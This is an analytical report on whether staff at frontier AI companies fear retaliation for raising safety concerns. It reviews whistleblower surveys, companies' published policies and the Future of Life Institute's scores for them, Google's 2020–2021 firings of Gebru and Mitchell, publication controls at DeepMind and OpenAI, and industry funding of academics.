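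But with so few reports, the plausible range runs from a fall of 48% to a rise of 16%, even if the reports are independent. A study of one firing could easily miss a real chilling effect, so an auditor would need to pool many firings, as with complaints about sidelining.

The comparison company is also imperfect, because its staff read the same news and some of them might become more cautious too, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Penney had the same difficulty, since the surveillance could have affected anyone. Comparing teams inside the company partly solves this. If the dismissals caused the silence, it should be greatest among people who worked with the three or dealt with evaluators themselves. Ordinary software bug reports, which nobody is afraid to file, shouldn't fall much.

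The researcher should leave the dismissed employees out of the figures from before the firing. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, so contacts with METR would probably have fallen when he left even if nobody else had changed their behavior. She should also choose the dates and outcomes before seeing the data, then run the same test on months when nothing happened. If drops in those months are equally large, the drop after the firing is weak evidence that employees censored themselves.

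New confidentiality rules are the hardest confound to rule out, because a company may introduce them in response to the same dispute that led to the dismissals. OpenAI introduced its protocol for embedded assessors weeks after the firings, and the protocol could have replaced many informal messages with scheduled interviews. A researcher could look separately at reports to managers, which such rules shouldn't affect. If those reports also fell, fear would be a more likely explanation.

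When employees report fewer problems, there may have been fewer to report. A company could rule out this explanation by planting problems itself. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people report them. Similarly, an auditor could insert an obvious error into the safety results for an upcoming model and record how many of the reviewers who opened the file objected. Repeating this every few months would show whether people had become less willing to speak. But employees who discovered the test might trust the company less, and the auditor would have to remove the error before anyone relied on the results.

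## What surveys and interviews of AI employees have found

Few people have directly asked staff at frontier AI companies whether they are afraid to speak out, and nobody seems to have published a list experiment or randomized-response survey of them. Most of the direct evidence comes from AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, and from interviews for a 2024 US government report. The companies have also answered written questions about their reporting systems, but their answers are poor evidence of how employees feel about using those systems.

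### The 2026 survey by AIWI and Coventry University

In 2026 AIWI opened an anonymous online survey, developed with Coventry University, to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

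AIWI can't ask for work email addresses because its survey is anonymous, so it checks indirectly that respondents work at AI companies. It recruits through what it calls "verified entry points", but doesn't say what they are. It asks trivial questions that only someone inside one of these companies should be able to answer, and watches for odd patterns in how people move through the form. Afterwards it removes answers that conflict with one another.

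These checks would probably catch a prankster but might miss a former employee with a grudge or, since AIWI doesn't track internet addresses, a current employee who fills in the form three times. A few such responses matter in a small sample. If 90 genuine employees answer and 30% of them report fear, ten false responses reporting fear would raise the result to 37%.

Recruitment could easily distort the result more than impostors do. According to its survey page, AIWI supports whistleblowers and is building a coalition against federal preemption of AI laws. Worried employees are more likely to have heard of the group and to spend 15 minutes on its survey, which would make fear look more common than it is. But the most frightened employees may not answer, which would make fear look less common. They may also notice that AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in one place on the page and describes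 monitoring "metadata on survey completion" in another. AIWI probably means only timing and navigation within the form, but a nervous employee might still decide not to respond.

Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, which helps protect respondents but doesn't make them representative. Some people at Coventry also share AIWI's aims. Dimitrios Kafteranis, a Coventry scholar, is a partner in AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and a doctoral researcher writing for the university argues for financial rewards to offset the career risks of speaking out.

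AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so employees can't help or hurt their employer by slanting their answers. But this means its report may not show whether, for example, xAI's staff are more afraid than Anthropic's.

### AIWI's earlier survey and interviews

AIWI began its research in early 2024. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview, its founder, Karl Koch, said the group had talked to 170 governance researchers "and some insiders". Most of these people therefore didn't work at the companies. AIWI also surveyed insiders separately, and the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, summarized the results:

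- A majority didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.
- About half lacked confidence in their own ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.
- None were confident that regulators would understand their concerns and act on them effectively.
- More than 90% couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers.

None of these figures measures fear of retaliation. An employee might keep quiet even at a company that had never punished anyone, because she doubts that her concern is serious or that a regulator would understand it.

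Labenz's summary didn't include the number of respondents, and the percentages mean little without it. If only five people answered and all five lacked confidence in regulators, the true share among insiders could be as low as 55%. If 30 people answered and all 30 lacked confidence, the share would probably be at least 90%. Both figures assume a random sample, which a small advocacy group would struggle to get from secretive companies.

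Labenz also has a personal interest in the subject. He has made small donations to AIWI, and he says he lost his place on the team testing GPT-4 for OpenAI after taking his concerns about the project to the company's board.

AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors. A large share of them didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. AIWI also found that employees suspected a report would achieve nothing, or even that the system was a trap. At least one former insider said managers were automatically notified when someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing.

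Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An employee could reasonably suspect a trap, since the person taking notes might be preparing a defense against her complaint rather than investigating it.

AIWI also quotes two people from its anonymous survey. One felt uncomfortable asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. The other was the employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The second quotation is the clearest statement of fear in AIWI's published material, and it fits the general workplace surveys, in which coldness and exclusion were much more common than demotion. But it records only what one person expected to happen. AIWI chose the quotation for a campaign page and doesn't say how many respondents expected no consequences.

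### Which companies publish their policies

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 targeting Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI among them had a public whistleblowing policy at the time. Anthropic published its partial policy that December, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credited it as the first to do so without a scandal or pressure from regulators.

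The latest count is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence for the index until 3 June 2026. It found public policies only at Anthropic and OpenAI, so four of AIWI's six companies still had none.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of companies' answers to the institute's questions, Google counted its code of conduct as a public whistleblowing policy. The code tells employees where to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Google also has internal whistleblowing policies that outsiders can't read. Meta gives its staff a whistleblower policy and summarizes it in its code of conduct. As of mid-2026, Meta was also writing procedures for reporting catastrophic risks.

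A public policy would help the employee who felt uncomfortable asking, because she could read it without anyone knowing. Anthropic has gone a little further, according to what it told the Future of Life Institute: its February 2026 revision lets employees ask informally about possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That could help people who aren't sure their concern is serious, if they trust whoever answers.

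### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute asks companies 16 questions about their whistleblowing systems. The answers show what companies say they promise, and comparing rounds shows how quickly that can change. xAI gave quite different answers in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 round and in the one it published that November:

| Question | xAI, summer 2025 | xAI, November 2025 |
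|---|---|---|
| Can investigators start without management's approval? | No | Yes |
| Can employees report anonymously? | No | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards |
| Which concerns does the policy cover? | Violations of law, other credible safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, and misleading claims | Violations of law |
| Which forms of retaliation does it explicitly forbid? | Dismissal, demotion, lower pay, blacklisting and legal action, among others | None of those listed |

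xAI may have rewritten its policy in between, or a different person may have filled in the form. Outsiders can't tell, because xAI hasn't published the policy.

OpenAI's answers are easier to check. In both 2025 rounds it said it had no specific timelines for handling reports. In 2026 it said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30, which matches its revised policy. The Future of Life Institute also asked whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, and OpenAI chose the most protective answer available. That answer is misleading on its own, because OpenAI's accompanying note mentioned only government agencies and its published policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

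The institute also scored each company's system from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' own answers. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google finished slightly ahead of OpenAI, although anyone can read OpenAI's policy and few outsiders have seen Google's internal ones. Google got full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, apparently because the company said it protects such disclosure. The companies know that the institute will publish a grade, so they have a reason to give flattering answers.

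The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's policy reasonable but thought Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and each breach could cost her $50,000.

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work. A zero may just mean that the institute found no information, so some companies may have figures they haven't published. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally gave METR some information about how much its employees used the system.

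Meeting the institute's standard for a healthy reporting culture would provide something close to the missing figure. The standard calls for at least one anonymized survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", so a company could meet it even if 30% of staff didn't agree. The index reports no such survey for any of the nine companies. Large employers often ask their staff similar questions, so some of these companies could probably publish a result fairly soon.

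### The Gladstone interviews of 2024

The US State Department commissioned the company Gladstone AI to report on the national security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, March 2024). Some of these employees privately criticized their companies' approach to safety or thought the companies' security was too weak. Perrigo doesn't say how many of the experts worked at the four companies.

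Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of those with concerns thought they would probably lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. This fear is different from the fear of losing pay or friends. A researcher who believes she is one of the few people arguing for caution might stay silent in public to keep her influence. A ban on retaliation would only partly help her, because her colleagues could still stop confiding in her.

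Readers have only Harris's summary of this fear, and the people he heard from weren't a representative sample of staff. He called his team a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe, and contented employees had no reason to contact it. Gladstone's report also recommended government action, and alarming interviews supported that recommendation.

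The interviews are now mostly of historical interest. They took place before OpenAI ended its non-disparagement terms, before SB 53 and before the October 2026 dismissals. The worry about influence may have changed least, since no law guarantees anyone a say in launch decisions.

### Polls of other workers

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily recognized problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to address them. They seem to have been held back more by a lack of power than by fear. A senior researcher at a frontier AI company may have much more power than these engineers, though a junior one may not.

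A broader 2026 poll of 2,400 executives and employees did ask about retaliation. Three in ten employees feared retaliation for reporting harmful behavior by an AI system, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. These employees use AI at work rather than build it. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, sponsored the poll and could benefit if executives conclude that they need better control of their AI tools.

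Some employees may also have feared ordinary discipline, since someone who reports a chatbot's mistake might have to admit that they shouldn't have been using it. In the same poll, 16% of employees said they used AI systems their employer had explicitly banned, and more than a third had uploaded confidential or sensitive company information to public AI tools.

Applying the three-in-ten figure to OpenAI or Anthropic would be guesswork, because their staff differ so much from most office workers in bargaining power, pay and choice of employers.

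### Open disagreement inside the companies

Fear doesn't silence everyone, as the OpenAI petition and Evan Hubinger's public criticism of Anthropic showed. But these examples show more about employees' willingness to voice opinions than about their willingness to disclose evidence of danger. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and it reveals no secrets. An employee might sign and still be afraid to tell anyone outside her team that a model had failed a test.

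The Future of Life Institute cites a British tribunal claim by a Google DeepMind engineer who says the company dismissed him after he protested its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for expressing opinions.

AIWI has published 22 case studies of people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies, drawn mostly from public reports. Six are about named people, most of whom complained internally first, and 16 are about anonymous sources. In one of the anonymous cases, xAI's safety team reportedly raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and xAI did not act on them.

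The outcomes of the named cases vary. As of March 2026, AIWI listed Shane Jones as still working at Microsoft, two years after he wrote letters about the company's image generator.

Sixteen of the 22 cases are anonymous, but that share is not a good measure of fear, because AIWI has published only some of the more than 70 cases it found. A source who passes on confidential documents also has good reason to stay anonymous to avoid being sued, even if her employer welcomes criticism. AIWI reports that OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. The tool could frighten someone who only wanted to complain about a leaked plan, but OpenAI could also use it to find a person selling secrets.

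### How common is fear?

The sources differ in whom they reached and in how directly they recorded fear:

| Source | Frontier AI staff included | Who is probably missing | Evidence of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI and Coventry survey, 2026 | Unknown until AIWI publishes | Former staff, contractors and people who distrust AIWI | None published |
| AIWI's earlier survey and interviews | An unclear number | Staff with no concerns, and those too frightened to talk | Reported by respondents, but with no percentage |
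| Gladstone interviews, 2024 | Some of more than 200 experts | Contented staff | Reported secondhand by the interviewer |
| Companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute | None, because the companies answered | Employees | None |
| Manchester interviews, 2026 | None identified | Most frontier AI staff | At most inferred, from engineers' lack of power |
| Writer's poll, 2026 | None identified | Most frontier AI staff | Reported by three in ten employees |

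Some frontier AI employees expect to suffer for speaking out, mostly by losing influence or goodwill rather than their jobs. The evidence doesn't show whether 5% of staff expect this or 60%. There is somewhat better evidence that employees don't understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, since many of the insiders AIWI reached didn't know how theirs worked. These problems would be easier to fix than fear, and fixing them might reduce fear a little.

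No published figures show what share of staff at any frontier AI company fear retaliation, distinguish fear of dismissal from fear of subtler penalties, or show how many employees withheld a safety concern out of fear. There are also no comparisons between companies, between junior and senior staff, or between visa holders and permanent residents.

There is also no measure of change over time. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but no survey from before the dismissals provides a baseline. If AIWI collected most of its responses before October, its report could provide one, and a second survey with the same questions could show whether fear had grown.

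## Google's 2020–2021 firings and what corporate researchers publish

Google parted with the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Critics have often argued that their treatment scared company researchers away from studying the harms of their employers' products. We can't yet tell from surveys whether a dismissal made AI researchers quieter, but research papers are public and dated, and enough time has passed to look for changes in what company researchers publish.

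### The disputed paper

In autumn 2020 Gebru and six coauthors, four of them also at Google, finished a paper on large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. They argued that these models take a lot of energy to train, absorb prejudice from internet text that nobody has properly examined, and write so fluently that readers may think the models understand the text. Google already used language models in its search engine, so the criticism applied to a technology that mattered to the company's main business.

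Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published in full two internal emails that contain much of what is known about the dispute. Gebru sent one of them to a list for women at Google's AI division and their allies. She said she had told public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comments. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked who had objected and why, Google let her manager read her the feedback from a confidential document but wouldn't tell her who had written it. She replied in detail and, by her account, Google ignored her.

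Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff a different explanation. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper one day before its deadline, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for feedback. The reviewers then decided that it overlooked research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Dean said publicly that the paper raised valid points but had "important gaps", according to an Associated Press report on Gadgets 360.

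Much of this is compatible, since Gebru could have warned the policy staff months ahead and still have given the formal reviewers only a day. The main disagreement is over whether Google applied its usual rules. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard.

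### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, including that it give her the exact feedback and the names of everyone consulted. Dean wrote that Gebru would leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused. Google ended her employment immediately, and Dean told staff that it had accepted her resignation.

Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation* reports that Gebru replied, "I hadn't resigned." She said she had planned to continue the discussion after her vacation. She also quoted the email telling her that her employment was over, in which a senior manager called her message to the women's list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

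"Resignation" is a poor description of Gebru's departure even if Dean's account is accurate. She had offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google set the date without consulting her, partly because of something she had written to colleagues. But Google was entitled to refuse the conditions, and by threatening to leave, Gebru took the risk that Google would agree.

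The email also makes it harder to say why she lost her job. In it, she told colleagues that their documents about diversity achieved nothing and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on Google from outside. Dean complained that hundreds of people had received the email. If it was the deciding factor, Google punished her for what she said about its treatment of women and Black employees, and the paper on language models was only background. That might have given her a better legal claim, because federal law protects reasonable complaints about discrimination but had no equivalent protection for warnings about AI. The public evidence doesn't show whether Google would have acted over the paper or the email alone.

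### The review of "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added a stage to its research review. The report, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), described internal webpages on which Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects. These included face analysis, categorizing people by race or gender, bias in Google's own services, and systems that recommend content. Three employees said the policy began in June, so it can't have been a response to the dispute over Gebru. Reuters could not determine whether her paper had gone through this review.

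Reuters found at least three papers on which Google had asked authors to avoid casting its technology in a negative light:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they shouldn't hide the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarization. The published version said instead that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors removed all references to Google products.
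- According to one source, the authors of a paper on understanding a foreign language softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- Researchers who showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers. They removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law, and Google then let them publish.

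The third change is the easiest to defend, since few company lawyers would let staff speculate in print that the company's technology breaks the law. But secrecy explains very little of the changes, because Google added the new stage to a standard review that already checked papers for trade secrets.

Google still published on these subjects despite the review. Dean said its researchers had produced more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. A count of papers by topic would miss much of what Reuters described, because the recommendation paper was still published on the same topic but with a more positive message.

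### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell was one of four researchers who told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm, and she warned of "a serious problem of censorship". In January 2021 Google cut off her access to its systems because she had downloaded and shared emails about Gebru's departure, according to Business Insider's *Google fires top AI ethicist 2 months after co-leader's ousting*. She also criticized the company on Twitter that month. Google fired her on 19 February after a weeks-long investigation.

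Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes Google's statement that Margaret Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". This is a much clearer reason than Google gave for Gebru's exit, and most large companies forbid staff to take such files.

However, internal emails may be the only evidence an employee has that her company mistreated a colleague. As in the OpenAI cases, the best test would be how Google treated people who moved similar files for other reasons, but Google hasn't published that information.

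### Protests, departures and promised changes

The first dismissal, Gebru's, didn't silence everyone straight away. Dave and Dastin (2021) reported for Reuters that thousands of Google workers protested over her departure. A group of Google's AI researchers went further and sent management a list of demands, which included removing Megan Kacholia from their reporting line (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). Kacholia was the vice president who had decided with Dean to reject the paper.

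Google made some concessions. It put responsible AI research under a new executive, Marian Croak, and told employees it would adjust its policies on research and diversity, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Dean apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals, according to a Bloomberg report on Gadgets 360. Reuters later heard a recording of a staff meeting at which research managers promised a clearer review process by July and said most papers would need no extra vetting. These changes addressed confusion over procedure, but Google kept the power to veto a paper.

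Two engineers resigned in protest early in 2021. Samy Bengio, a research leader who had managed Gebru, resigned that spring, and Apple soon hired him, according to headlines collected on NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page. A senior scientist known to have supported her could evidently still find a job at another large technology company.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit, exactly a year after she left Google. Mitchell joined Hugging Face later in 2021 and became its chief ethics scientist. Both have continued to criticize large AI companies, and in 2025 Mitchell and her coauthors argued in a paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Neither joined another frontier company, but this is weak evidence that those companies would have refused to hire them, because given their views they may not have wanted to work at one.

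The disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021. Researchers have since cited it thousands of times, no doubt partly because Google's attempt to stop it made it famous. Google couldn't suppress a paper with outside coauthors, but it could keep its remaining employees from taking credit for it. The acknowledgments state that seven people did the work but that some had to remove their names at their employer's request. Only four names appear on the paper, one of them a thinly disguised version of Mitchell's.

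### Did companies publish less afterwards?

Company participation in the main AI conferences declined after about 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences. It found that the share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024.

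Secrecy after ChatGPT can't explain the earlier decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after that year's conferences had chosen their papers. Gnewuch and Ruas offer ordinary explanations, such as corporate cost-cutting and a growing tendency after the pandemic to post papers online and skip the conference. Some of the decline that Coakley and colleagues found may also have begun before Gebru left.

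A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean companies published fewer papers, either. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. If companies contributed to 25% of 6,000 papers one year and 18% of 12,000 a few years later, their total would have risen from 1,500 to 2,160. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) found that AI preprints surged after ChatGPT's release and that universities still produced the most. Growth like that can shrink companies' share without anyone at a company becoming more cautious.

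More importantly, neither conference study tracks Google's own share from year to year or separates critical papers from the rest. Google's research as a whole remained influential. In 2022, only Google and Meta had more research impact than DeepMind, then a separate Google-owned lab, according to figures from the startup Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closer to measuring topic choice. It counts 67 papers from AI companies on high-risk uses of AI after release (4% of their total) and 217 from universities (6%). Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioral topics, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI. University researchers neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did, even though they have no product to protect. Research fashion or the difficulty of getting data therefore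 probably explains more of the neglect than fear does, although companies also fund some university research. The paper is a snapshot, so it can't show whether topic choice changed after the firings.

Counts of published work also miss research that stays inside a company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) acknowledges this limit and lists some mundane reasons why research goes unpublished, such as researchers not wanting to write a paper.

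However, Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same corporate group, were clearly still willing to publish on the subjects that Gebru's paper had covered, at least when researchers gave the company's efforts more credit. In December 2021 DeepMind researchers published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which set out 21 risks, including bias and environmental damage. Google researchers, including Dean, also wrote a paper in 2021 on the carbon emissions of training large models. They emphasized how far better chips, data centers and model designs could reduce those emissions, and they may well have been right.

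For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for AI ethics and concluded that people who raised ethical issues took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. The workers also struggled because managers cared most about launching products and companies kept reorganizing their teams. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about five years of such studies and found meaningful progress and persistent challenges. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so at least one large company lets its researchers publish about the industry's failings. These studies don't show whether ethics staff were more afraid after 2021 than before.

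Layoffs could have affected what corporate researchers publish more than fear did, because people who lose corporate research jobs can no longer publish from them, even if they are willing to speak out. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Microsoft closed an ethics team around the same time.

### Tighter controls at Google DeepMind

Commercial secrecy became a much stronger explanation from 2023. *The Washington Post* reported that Dean told staff that February to expect a new policy of sharing research only after Google had turned it into products. Two months later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, where Gebru had worked.

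In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the merged lab had adopted stricter publication rules. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, says DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals before publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked other papers altogether. The company told the *Financial Times* that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

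An embargo on a new training method is ordinary secrecy. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists said DeepMind had also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than rivals, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Anyone can test a publicly available model, so withholding its poor scores looks more like protecting Google's reputation than keeping a secret. Neither motive explains holding back criticism of a competitor very well, unless managers wanted to avoid a public fight.

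Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher, described the change under his own name. He led the 2020 paper on personal data that had needed more than 100 emails. In Carlini (2025), *Career Update*, he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his immediate managers.

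Carlini's account is good evidence that the controls existed, but it does not show that he was afraid to speak out. He complained internally, then publicly, and moved to Anthropic, which he said treated safety research as something to publish. He also acknowledged that he was privileged to be able to leave and that Anthropic had given him assurances others might not get. A junior researcher facing the same obstacles might choose an easier topic without anyone outside the company noticing.

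The most direct recent evidence of a deterrent at DeepMind comes from employment contracts rather than papers. In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that many staff in London had signed a non-disparagement clause that still applies after they leave. Dozens discussed it internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (report summarized in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). One employee said that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

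Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has begun dropping the clause from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Secrecy is a weak defense of the clause, because a company can protect its secrets with a confidentiality clause without banning criticism. If Google doesn't intend to enforce the old clauses, it could release people from them in writing.

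### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI faced similar complaints about its research on jobs and the economy. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings and that at least two employees had left because of it. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. In a farewell message quoted by Windows Central, he wrote that his team was turning into a "de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI was not only a research institution and should take responsibility for solving the problems its technology creates.

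More specific claims followed in spring 2026. Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarizes a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun, whose anonymous sources said that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had killed or sidelined five lines of research:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the divide between urban and rural users
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
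- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics". That is a fair reason to drop a 20-year forecast, but measuring how much electricity a company uses is applied research. Commercial secrecy could explain some of the withholding, because usage figures are valuable to competitors. But in September 2025 OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, coauthored by Cunningham, which reported that an early gender gap among users had closed. If OpenAI releases favorable usage data and withholds similar data that is unfavorable, secrecy isn't the main reason. Outsiders can't check whether it does this, because they haven't seen the unreleased studies.

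Saunders contrasts this with Anthropic, which has published findings that some users regretted decisions they handed to its model Claude, and that junior engineers understood their work less when Claude helped. This suggests that competition doesn't force a frontier company to hide unflattering research. He also notes that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad news, so its openness also has commercial value.

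### How to separate fear from secrecy

Managers who block a paper and researchers who are afraid to write one can leave the same gap in the published record. Separating them would require a company's internal review records, including drafts that never came out. An auditor could sort the drafts into two kinds and see where each disappeared:

| Explanation | Drafts describing a valuable new method, with no criticism of the company | Drafts criticizing the company's products using only public information |
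|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Managers delay or block more of them | Little change |
| Protecting the company's reputation | Little change | Managers block or rewrite more of them |
| Fear among researchers | Little change | Researchers submit fewer of them |

Layoffs would probably reduce both kinds of draft, and a change in research fashion should show up at universities too. The best period to examine at Google is the 21 months between Mitchell's dismissal and the release of ChatGPT, before the race to build chatbots gave every company a new reason for secrecy. DeepMind would be a useful comparison for that period because it had the same owner but separate research managers. As with any before-and-after study, the auditor should leave out Gebru, Mitchell and others who left.

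A fall in critical drafts still wouldn't prove that researchers were afraid for their jobs. Researchers who expect a veto may decide that a critical paper would waste six months, even if they are confident of keeping their jobs. The auditor would have to ask them why they held back, or look at cases where the company made approval easier without reassuring people about their careers. If the number of critical drafts quickly rose again in those cases, the expectation of a veto had probably been the main obstacle.

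Outsiders could run a rougher test by following researchers who change employers. If people who leave Google for universities start publishing criticism of its products within a year or two, while similar people who move to other AI companies don't, something about working for an AI company was probably holding them back. Some would have left because they already wanted to write such criticism, so the test would work best on people who lost their jobs in general layoffs.

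## Academics, evaluators and job seekers who depend on AI companies

AI companies can also influence people they don't employ by giving them benefits that could later be withheld. Grants and computing credits pay for experiments that few universities could afford. Access to an unreleased model lets a researcher study behavior that other outsiders can't see. Companies also offer professors part-time jobs and hire their students as interns, and many of those students hope for a permanent job afterwards.

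AI companies can discourage criticism from academics without threatening them. A tenured professor is hard to fire, but she may soften a paper about Google if her doctoral students want internships there. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade. When he left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said the company had acted very responsibly, so loyalty or tact probably held him back more than fear did.

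### Industry money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known study of these ties and compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto, looking for funding from any of 14 technology companies. They could determine the funding of 83 professors, and 48 of those (58%) had received company money at some point in their careers. They couldn't trace the funding of the other 52, so the share among all 135 could be anywhere from 36% to 74%.

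In a smaller group who worked on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie to a large technology company, counting internships, joint appointments and sabbaticals as well as grants.

These counts show how many professors might have had a reason to be tactful, but not whether any held back. A small grant 15 years ago counts the same as one that pays for half a laboratory today. A professor may have thought well of a company before it funded her, and companies may prefer to fund people who already agree with them. Counting by career also gives a much higher figure than counting by paper. Gnewuch and Ruas's study, which counted by paper, put industry funding at no more than 11%.

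Medical research has better evidence on how sponsorship affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review, found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about 34% more often than other studies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for trials they expect to succeed. No comparable review of research on AI companies' products seems to exist.

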